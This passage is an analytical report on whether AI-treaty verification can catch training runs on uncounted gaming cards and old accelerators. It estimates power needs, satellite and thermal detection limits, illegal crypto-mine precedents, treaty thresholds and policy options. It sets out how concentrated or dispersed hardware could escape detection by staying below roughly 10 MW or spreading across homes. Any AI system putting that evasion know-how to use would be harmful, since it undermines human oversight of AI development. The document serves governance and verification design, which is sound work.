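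The server allowance is the weakest part of the gaming-card estimate, because its factor of 1.74 comes from the GB200 NVL72, a dense rack of Nvidia AI chips. Gaming cards also need substantial servers. For the RoundPipe tests, Luo and colleagues ran eight RTX 4090s in a machine with a Xeon server processor and 800 GB of memory. But a plain server uses less power in one respect, because it has no fast links between its cards. A factor of 1.4 would lower the site's estimated power to 15 MW, and the H100's factor of about 2.1 would raise it to 23 MW.

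Utilisation matters more. Using the range from the engineering calculations, the site needs 11 MW at 70% utilisation and 35 MW at 22%. Only small pools of gaming cards have reached 70%, and even at that level the site would need nearly twice as much power as H100s running at 40%.

Newer gaming cards would not reduce the power the run needs. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, and the run would take 13,800 of them, which again comes to 19 MW. Newer data-centre chips would bring it down to about 3.4 MW, since Epoch AI allows 2,090 watts of computing equipment for each chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers and counts each chip as 2.53 H100e. Gaming cards would therefore need nearly six times as much power as these chips, compared with about three times as much as the previous generation of AI chips.

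The same effect appears at a real site, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 MW of computing equipment for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's survey, needs 0.84 kilowatts per H100e, and a pool of RTX 4090s would need about 4.7.

The electricity bill would not deter anyone. If the RTX 4090 site ran at full capacity for 100 days, it would use 46 gigawatt-hours, compared with 14 for the H100 site. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the RTX 4090 site's electricity would cost $3.7 million, about a tenth of the price of its cards.

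### Larger runs

If utilisation stays the same, ten times as much training in the same 100 days needs ten times as many chips, and so ten times as much power.

| Training run, in FLOP | H100 | A100 | V100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6 MW | 12 MW | 17 MW | 19 MW |
| 10^26 | 60 MW | 120 MW | 170 MW | 190 MW |
| 10^27 | 600 MW | 1,200 MW | 1,700 MW | 1,900 MW |

The figures for gaming cards in the lower two rows are too low, because most cards in a single conventional run of that size would be waiting for work. A waiting card draws less power than a busy one, but the operator still has to install power and cooling for all of them. No existing site is large enough for the last row. A 10^27 run on RTX 4090s would need about 1,370 MW of computing equipment, not counting cooling, while Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW.

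The same conversion works for the hardware that one project might obtain. The central estimate was 31,000 H100e of gaming cards and 60,000 H100e of older accelerators. If the gaming cards are as efficient as the RTX 4090 and the older accelerators are A100s, the computing equipment would need about 320 MW in total, twice the average of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's survey. Even the low estimate of 5,000 H100e would need a site of about 23 MW. A pool large enough to worry about would therefore be a large industrial installation if it were all in one place.

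### What satellite images can establish

An image can show that a building has a lot of cooling equipment without showing whether the machines inside train AI models, mine cryptocurrency or serve web pages.

Epoch AI's analysts look for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, visible as rows of boxes with fans on top; a line of backup generators; and an electrical substation. If the images are sharp enough to count fans, at about 30 centimetres per pixel, the analysts can also estimate power. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The flow rate in the building's permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

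Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It has made at least one big mistake, when it took the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Some sites have no obvious cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

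Converting power into training capacity adds a larger error when the chip type is unknown. A 20 MW site could contain about 17,000 H100e if it held GB200 servers, but only about 3,000 H100e if it held RTX 4090s. Analysts usually look up which chips the owner has bought, which works for Google or Microsoft but not for hardware that no record covers.

Images are most useful for following a site that the analyst already knows about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's press releases. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but pictures from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed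 35 gas turbines where the owner had been offered permits for 15, and the owner began removing the extra ones after residents complained.

Finding an unknown site is harder, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to it. Its study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may be in ordinary city buildings. Epoch AI finds most sites through news reports, company announcements and permits, then confirms them with satellite images. After a news report said that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county for newly cleared land and recognised the company's usual building design.

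Even with all these sources, Epoch AI estimates that its survey covered only 45% of the world's AI computing power in November 2026 (90% confidence interval: 30% to 78%). It warns that many sites below 100 MW are missing, though the survey does include some below 50 MW. Globaia, a website that republishes the data, lists one in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and 1,448 A100s, which is about 17 MW of computing equipment by the allowances above, and the list may include smaller ones. The RTX 4090 site would have about 14 MW of such equipment, so it would be close to the lower end of what this kind of survey finds. Epoch AI also does not try to find owners who want to stay unknown.

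### The 10-megawatt line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines where detection fails. Its main evidence is Joshua Clymer's test of a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Cooling equipment explains why the line might fall about there. Cooling towers are worth installing only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW computing site can fit into about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket. A 0.1 MW site fits into a 12-metre container with the kind of air conditioning that 43% of US commercial buildings have.

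If the line is right, the hardware that chip accounting misses would be easier to see than the H100s for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The H100 site, at 6 MW, falls below the line, and the sites with leftover hardware, at 12 to 19 MW, fall above it.

The evidence for this is thin, however. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, and four missed sites give little indication of where between 3.2 and 10 MW the program starts to fail. Their paper also excludes consumer graphics cards. A building full of gaming cards might use large fans and outside air for cooling, as many mining farms do, and would then lack the cooling towers that make a small data centre look odd.

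They also assume about 1 kilowatt per H100e, so they treat 10 MW as 10,000 H100e. But with servers, networking and cooling included, 10 MW supports about 4,900 H100s, or about 9,100 RTX 4090s, which equal only 1,500 H100e. They also conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. At 1 kilowatt each, 100,000 H100e would need a 100 MW building. Filled with RTX 4090s, that building would hold about 15,000 H100e, enough for roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if utilisation did not fall.

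A search of a whole country also produces false alarms. Suppose an inspector scans a million commercial buildings for five hidden sites, using a program that finds all five but wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. The program would list about 1,005 addresses, 99.5% of them false alarms. The list is still useful because the inspector can narrow it using other records, but somebody has to visit or investigate each address that remains.

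### Power records and heat

An electricity company knows how much power each large customer uses and when. An office or a shop uses much more by day than by night, but a training cluster uses a nearly constant amount around the clock. Electricity records therefore narrow the search for training clusters, even in buildings that look ordinary from outside.

Many other customers also draw power at a steady rate. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The 19 MW gaming-card site would be small by comparison. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide between 335 and 1,325, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. At 1 MW, the customers with steady demand also include large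 hotels and cold stores.

Mining is the hardest of these to tell apart, because miners used the same cards. An Ethereum miner's card used about 145 watts, including its share of the farm's other power use, so the 19 MW site would match a mining farm with 130,000 cards. No known Ethereum farm was that big, and there has been little reason to run a large hall of graphics cards for Ethereum since the currency ended mining in 2022. An inspector who saw gaming cards inside would have good grounds for asking what they were doing, but someone with only the electricity meter readings could not tell the hall from one full of Bitcoin machines.

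Obtaining power records also requires the electricity company's cooperation. A government enforcing its own law can realistically expect this, but under an international agreement, the state under suspicion may own the company or be able to instruct it.

Thermal images can be taken without such cooperation. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells them, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The chillers and transformers in use appear warm and the others cool, so a viewer can tell which parts of the site are running. This could expose an owner who falsely declares a hall empty. But SatVu picked a well-known site, and the heat from a mine looks like the heat from a data centre. SatVu's press release promotes the image as a sample of what its images reveal about data centres in general.

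Full midday sun delivers about one kilowatt per square metre, so 19 MW of heat equals the sunlight falling on fewer than three football pitches. A thermal camera can still detect it because the heat comes out of a few vents and fans on a small plot and continues at night.

### How police and utilities found illegal mines

Several governments have some practice in looking for hidden computers because they have hunted for illegal cryptocurrency mines. Investigators often found the machines but were wrong or unsure about their purpose.

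In May 2021, West Midlands Police in England raided an industrial unit in Sandwell that they thought was a cannabis farm. They had heard of people coming and going at all hours, the unit had suspicious wiring and ventilation, and a police drone had detected a strong source of heat. Inside they found about 100 bitcoin-mining machines running on stolen electricity. That many machines draw perhaps 100 to 300 kilowatts, far too little for the satellite methods to detect. Heat was useful evidence at that scale because a tip had already led the police to the building, but it didn't show them what was inside.

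Two months later, Ukraine's security service announced that it had uncovered an illegal cryptocurrency farm in a warehouse in Vinnytsia, with about 3,800 games consoles among some 5,000 devices. The local electricity company denied that anyone had stolen its power, and the Ukrainian business outlet Delo reported that the consoles were playing a football game automatically to earn virtual items for sale. The warehouse is probably the closest precedent for a hidden pool of consumer hardware, and the authorities apparently misidentified its purpose even after entering it.

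The largest numbers come from Malaysia, where the energy ministry said in November 2025 that the national utility had found 13,827 premises mining with stolen electricity since 2020. The cost was 4.6 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion), or roughly $80,000 per site. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $80,000 would pay for about 90 kilowatts of continuous power for a year, which is what 80 RTX 4090s need with servers and cooling.

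A utility found thousands of sites, each a hundredth of the size needed for satellite monitoring, because their operators were stealing electricity. It can detect theft by comparing the power it sends into a district with the power that customers' meters record there, but this method misses operators who pay for their electricity. Announcements of these finds also leave out searches that turned up nothing, so they give no rate of false alarms. They are good evidence that inspectors can find small computing sites when they have legal access and a specific anomaly to follow, but weak evidence that inspectors could find a site that breaks no electricity rules.

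### Hardware at many sites

All these methods depend on a site that stands out. If the 17,500 RTX 4090s were split evenly across twenty sites, each would hold 875 cards and need about 1 MW, a demand similar to that of hotels, hospitals and supermarkets. The total power and heat would be the same, but no single image or meter reading would capture more than a twentieth of it.

The signal almost disappears in private homes. A gaming PC under full load uses roughly 600 watts, about as much as a small electric heater and a little over half the average consumption of an American home. The run would need about 34,000 cards at the 20.5% utilisation that Pluralis measured over the internet, and their PCs would draw about 20 MW in total. Even if all of these PCs were in New York City, they would add only about 0.2% to the city's peak demand of 11,000 MW, much less than a change in the weather does.

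Dispersal does create internet traffic that a single site lacks. Chips in a normal data centre exchange their updates over an internal network, and little of that traffic goes outside, but a run split between sites has to send its updates over the internet. Lidin and colleagues compressed each site's updates to about 2 GB per round, so a site that fetched updates from 19 others every 21 minutes would download about 240 megabits a second on average. An internet provider could in principle notice the regular timing, but the volume is only that of ten to fifteen high-quality video streams and would be ordinary for a business connection.

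Scher and Thiergart say one of their main reasons for tracking chips instead of buildings is that distributed training lets many data centres act as one. This also rules out tracking gaming cards through buildings, but the cards can't be tracked directly either, because nobody keeps records of who owns them.

The remaining source of evidence is the people needed to buy and install the cards, write the software and keep everything running. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and base three of their six layers of verification on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. They consider whistleblower programmes simple and almost ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are.

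The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is then 18% with 20 people and 63% with 100. Real informants are not independent, and in a state that punishes them severely the chance may be far below 1%. Still, the calculation shows why spreading a project across many sites also carries a risk to secrecy. Twenty sites need more technicians, landlords and suppliers than one, although, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, each site employs fewer people and attracts less attention.

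A pool that relied on volunteers or paid contributors could hardly be kept secret. Its organizers would have to persuade tens of thousands of owners to install its software, and any of those owners could talk to a journalist. Folding@home, Node0 and Covenant-72B all recruited in public, and an observer could learn about a pool like these from its website.

Purchases are more informative for a project that buys its own cards. The 17,500 cards would be 0.14% of a quarter's worldwide shipments, too few to show up in sales totals, but a distributor who sold that many to one customer would remember it. The Chinese purchases of 2026 are the best test so far of what outsiders can notice. A million cards of 300 to 600 watts each, with servers and cooling, need between 0.7 and 1.5 gigawatts, comparable to the largest AI data centre in the world. Yet the news came from people in the trade. The cards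 were spread across several companies' existing data centres and apparently attracted no attention from outside.

### Counted or not, concentrated or dispersed

Which methods can work depends on whether a record of the chips exists and whether the chips are in one place. The table applies to a run of about 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

| | Concentrated in one site | Dispersed over many sites |
|---|---|---|
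| **Chips counted** (H100s, or A100s in a full registry) | Records show who holds the chips. At about 6 MW for H100s, the building may be too small to find from space, so images serve mainly to check declared sites. | Records still work, because they follow each chip. Buildings, power and heat add little. |
| **Chips not counted** (gaming cards, unregistered older accelerators) | Records show nothing. The site needs 12 to 19 MW, so images and power records could put it on a list of suspects, but only an inspection or an informant could identify it. | Neither records nor buildings help much. Detection depends on sellers, staff, contributors and intelligence agencies. |

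The top row is less certain than it looks, because researchers can know that a chip exists without knowing where it is. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million that researchers could trace to an owner. Facilities that Epoch AI had identified at that time held only 15% of the total. An agreement with inspections and compulsory declarations would do much better than outsiders working from public sources, but it would start with many chips whose locations are unknown.

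Facility detection is most useful in the lower left cell, where it is the only technical method available, but it would have to continue there indefinitely. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors need to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement begins, if they follow every new chip from the factory from then on. Nobody follows the roughly 49 million graphics boards that makers ship each year, so finding no gaming-card site this year would be little evidence that there will be none next year.

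Outside observers can do least about the case in the lower right cell, but it is also where developers have achieved the least. Node0's scattered consumer cards did about one six-thousandth of the computation assumed in the table. A state or company that wanted 10^25 FLOP from uncounted hardware would currently have a much better chance with a single site, which would also give outside observers the most to see.

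## Proposed rules: where to set the line and what it would cost

Dispersed gaming cards are hard to detect from outside, so a rule covering them has to rely on owners, sellers and informants. A rule needs to cover them only if it sets its limits low enough. Published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand in the size of training run they would ban, and gaming cards hardly matter at the upper end of that range.

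### What three proposals do with consumer hardware

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest limits on clusters and training runs, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at all mental tasks) to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Their draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any set of chips above 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

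They chose 16 because they calculated that 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They also wanted to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and nobody would cross the threshold by accident with a few old games consoles.

The draft treaty does not exempt gaming cards. Its definition of an AI chip covers graphics processors and may extend to other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. Node0's 1,700 consumer cards were scattered around the world, but they would have been a covered cluster because they worked together on a task. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites the treaty as an example of proposals that generally leave out consumer hardware.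 The treaty does leave out a single gaming PC, but it would cover a pool such as Node0's.

The draft is less clear about sales. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above 1 H100e. If this means the speed of a single chip, no gaming card qualifies, since even an RTX 5090 reaches only 0.42 on the treaty's rating. If it means the size of an order, an order of three RTX 4090s would qualify.

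Baker and colleagues propose a much higher line, thousands of AI chips, and suggest that even hundreds of thousands might be practical. They count scattered chips as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. A much lower line, they argue, would intrude on smaller computing centres and even consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods, because verification often relies on random samples and approximations, and a small violation can look like statistical noise. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

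Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to further research whether anyone could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement, and this affects their conclusions. They expect tracking new chips to remain feasible as limits fall, because very few companies make the special memory and packaging that AI chips need, but gaming cards use neither. They also expect inspectors to keep control of chips in monitored facilities, though this is partly because their analysis leaves out older and general-purpose chips without built-in security.

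Four of the eight proposals they compare set numerical limits. Besides the draft treaty, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The table converts the limits into RTX 4090s, assuming 40% utilisation for training runs and using the card's full 16-bit rating for clusters.

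| Proposal | Bans training runs above | RTX 4090s for such a run in 100 days | Monitors or licenses clusters above | The same in RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 1,800 | 16 H100e | 48 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 17,500 | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | over 1.75 million | 10^17 FLOP/s | 300 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | over 1.75 million | 10^18 FLOP/s | 3,000 |

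A project with 350,000 gaming cards, the central estimate, could not exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, but half a percent of those cards could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

### A rising frontier and a fixed cap

The case for ignoring the tail runs as follows:

1. The main danger comes from the most capable models of the day.
2. Whoever has the most computing power trains the most capable models.
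3. Tracked computing power grows faster than the tail.
4. The tail therefore matters less each year.

The case for worrying about it starts from a different idea of danger:

1. A certain level of capability is dangerous no matter who reaches it or how far ahead others are.
2. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach that level.
3. The tail is not shrinking.
4. An ever smaller part of the tail is therefore enough.

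The third premise of the first argument holds up well at present. Tracked chips come to about 42 million H100e, and sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. If gaming cards improve at that rate and the number in use stays the same, the gaming stock will grow from 8.7 million H100e to about 15 million in two years. If the tracked total grows as fast as sales, it will reach about 260 million over the same period, and the gaming stock will fall from a fifth of the tracked total to under 6%.

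A pooled run of 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be about two years behind the frontier. The largest runs of that time probably use around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 150 times as much, and effective compute at the frontier grows about 12.6-fold a year (4.2-fold from larger runs and threefold from better algorithms). If the pool's hardware grows only 1.3-fold a year, its lag will be nearly four years by 2030. The calculation is generous to the pool, because it assumes that the operator knows the latest methods and can complete a run that nobody has yet done on gaming cards.

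A treaty that halts frontier AI development would remove the basis for this argument. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows limits on the yearly production of AI chips but does not restrict sales of other advanced chips between member countries. If the tracked stock froze at 42 million H100e and the gaming stock kept growing 1.3-fold a year, the gaming stock would match it after six years. Scher and colleagues also reject using shares at all, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

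The second argument depends mainly on algorithms. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Today, 1,800 RTX 4090s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. At the study's rate of progress, training an equally capable model in the same time would take 600 cards after one year, 67 after three years and 7 after five. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold on its own. Another discovery of that size would immediately reduce the number of cards needed from 1,800 to 250.

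Scher and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own treaty. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They propose restricting research into more efficient training, including decentralised methods that would work outside monitored facilities. If such restrictions slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year, then after five years the run would still need about 485 cards instead of 7. The restrictions would therefore do more to keep gaming cards harmless than any register of the cards could. But they are hard to enforce, because a new algorithm takes up no space and leaves no sales record. Scher and colleagues hope to enforce them by monitoring the people with the necessary skills, who they believe number only in the thousands or tens of thousands.

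Both arguments can be right, and the choice between them depends on whether governments can prepare for a capability before it spreads. Baker and colleagues think that a fixed limit probably can't hold indefinitely, and that verification should follow the frontier so that governments can understand new capabilities and use them for defence before many others have them. On this view, the pool's lag of two to four years gives governments time to prepare. Scher and colleagues think preparation will sometimes fail because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. If they are right, the lag would only delay the harm in those cases.

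Training limits also don't cover running finished models, which is what gaming cards do best. The draft treaty lets owners of small clusters run existing models, on the assumption that models as of August 2025 could not speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model is dangerous to run, rules would have to cover its use as well as its training. If the weights of such a model were public, millions of gaming PCs would matter even if nobody pooled them.

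### Seven ways to reach the tail

| Option | Part of the tail it reaches | Hardware already sold? | Cost in privacy | Cost in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting memory as well as speed | Mainly older accelerators and workstation cards | Yes | More small owners must register | Paperwork |
| Registering clusters | Pools in one place; dispersed pools if the organiser can be found | Yes | Owners disclose sites and chips; people with one PC disclose nothing | Paperwork, and sometimes moving the chips |
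| Recording bulk sales | New cards bought in quantity | Only through sellers' old records | Names of large buyers | Small |
| Location checks in new chips | Future cards and accelerators | Hardly | High for home PCs | Design costs, probably passed on to buyers |
| Buying back old accelerators | A100s and V100s | Yes | Low if voluntary | Billions of dollars, paid by taxpayers |
| Inspections | Pools in one place | Yes | Moderate for companies, severe for homes | Inspectors' wages and interrupted work |
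| Rewards for informants | Any project that several people know about | Yes | Risk of false or malicious reports | Small |

The draft treaty combines the first two options. A cluster is covered if it exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their total memory of 1,280 GB, which is enough to hold a model with 80 billion weights during training. The next table shows how many chips of each kind would exceed each limit.

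| Chip | Memory | Chips to pass the speed limit | Chips to pass the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 12 GB | 311 | 107 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 84 GB | at least 53 | 16 |
| V100 | 32 GB | 127 | 41 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 51 | 17 |

The memory test makes no difference for the best gaming cards, because they reach the speed limit before the memory limit. For A100s, V100s and the RTX Pro 5500, it lowers the line by a factor of about three. This is an advantage because these chips are probably the more useful part of the tail for training. The test also needs no new technology. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that hardware below registration thresholds could exceed existing training limits at extra cost, and recommends memory thresholds as one countermeasure.

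The same test weakens the claim that the line spares small owners. Sixteen H100s may cost $500,000, but 48 RTX 4090s cost about $96,000 at $2,000 each, and 17 used A100s might cost $41,000 to $61,000. A university department with three old servers of eight A100s each would have to register. So would a gaming café with 107 PCs, if each had a 12 GB card and the final definition of an AI chip included that card. Under the draft, chips can count as a cluster even if they have different owners or are switched off, so the rule could cover the graphics cards in a block of flats or a shop's stock. Redrafting could fix this, for example by requiring, as Baker and colleagues do, that one organisation controls the chips, and by exempting unopened stock.

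Under the draft, registering a small cluster might also mean moving its chips into a larger data centre and using them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. That is reasonable for a university laboratory, but a gaming café or a design studio needs its cards inside its own machines.

The draft gives governments one day to register clusters above 10,000 H100e, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. For a single H100e, the entry is "Never". Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods of finding chips at each of these sizes and mark none as useful for a single H100e.

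*Sales records* are much easier to keep for large orders than for single cards. A rule for large orders, such as those of 50 or more cards, would exempt nearly all gamers and apply mostly to distributors, PC makers and companies. It would have applied to many of the Chinese purchases of 2026. For hardware already sold, Scher and colleagues would ask makers and distributors for their records of the past few years. These records would help find companies that bought in bulk, but not cards that later changed owners or that someone collected from many small sellers.

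*Location checks* measure how long a chip takes to exchange signed messages with servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

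Software updates could add weaker checks to some existing chips, but owners can decline the updates. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the checks with security updates and expect them to work mainly against individuals, not states. For new hardware, they accept an estimate of two to five years to develop checks that could resist a capable state. Replacing today's gaming cards would take another four and a half years at current sales, so most cards would not have such checks until 2033 to 2036. The checks would also reveal the rough location of millions of home PCs to find a small number of pools. This is hard to justify for gaming cards, though much less so for accelerators and server cards, which few people keep at home.

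*Buying back* old accelerators looks affordable. The 600,000 H100e still working equal about 1.9 million A100s, which would cost $4.5 billion to $6.8 billion at the resale prices estimated earlier. The real cost would be higher, because sellers would raise their prices once they knew that governments wanted every chip. It would rise further as H100s reach the second-hand market. If their price falls 30% a year from $25,000, the 2.6 million H100e that may come up for sale in 2027 would cost about $22 billion.

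Governments would not have to buy all of these chips. Scher and colleagues also propose that owners keep their chips but house them in monitored facilities, with cheap electricity as an incentive. Broken chips would fetch a lower price, and inspectors would certify that they had been destroyed beyond repair. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering universities and start-ups tax incentives to move their chips into large data centres, or cheap access to public computing so that they don't need their own chips.

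The same approach would fail for gaming cards. Buying every working card with at least 16 GB of memory would cost about $35 billion at $1,000 each, and the sellers could spend the money on new cards.

*Inspections* can establish what a building contains, but an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Forty teams that each visited one site a day would need one to three years for a single round. They would still miss the smallest covered clusters, since 48 RTX 4090s need only about 0.05 megawatts. Inspectors therefore need sales records, electricity data or a tip to know where to go. Inspections cannot cover dispersed pools, because finding them would mean searching private homes.

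*Informants* can expose hardware of any kind or age, and a government pays only when the information is good. The 17,500 RTX 4090s needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $35 million, so even a $1 million reward would be small by comparison. Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward because governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread. People seem more likely to come forward in an open society than in a state that runs the secret project itself. Baker and colleagues doubt that methods based on people would reliably catch small-scale use of a frontier model, which takes only a few people. Rewards could also lead people to report neighbours who only own several gaming PCs, so a programme should require evidence of a large pool of hardware before anyone enters a home.

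### Whether dispersed training is urgent

Dispersed training does not yet seem to be a policy emergency. Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, below the thresholds of all four proposed bans. Each of its sites was as fast as at least 18 H100s, so the draft treaty would have covered every site separately. Node0's run on scattered consumer cards was too small even to need approval. Monitoring gaming PCs now would invade people's privacy to prevent banned training runs that nobody has come close to carrying out on such machines.

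The reply is that waiting could leave governments too little time. Covenant-72B already used about half the computing power the draft treaty would allow. If training runs over the internet keep growing fivefold a year, the next record could pass 10^24 FLOP within six months of the last, although the smaller runs since March 2026 suggest it will take longer. Hardware rules are also slow to take effect, because a graphics card sold today will probably still work in 2031 and secure location checks do not exist yet. If governments wait until someone trains a dangerous model on leftover hardware, people will already own the cards needed to train another.

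If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, governments can wait to deal with gaming cards, which are nowhere near that scale and are falling further behind. But 1,800 gaming cards in a single building could already break a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so anyone who proposes one needs a plan for consumer hardware before it takes effect. Under either limit, the least intrusive measures could start now without a register of people who own a gaming PC. These include keeping records of bulk orders, counting memory in cluster thresholds, and paying universities and companies to move their old A100s into monitored data centres.
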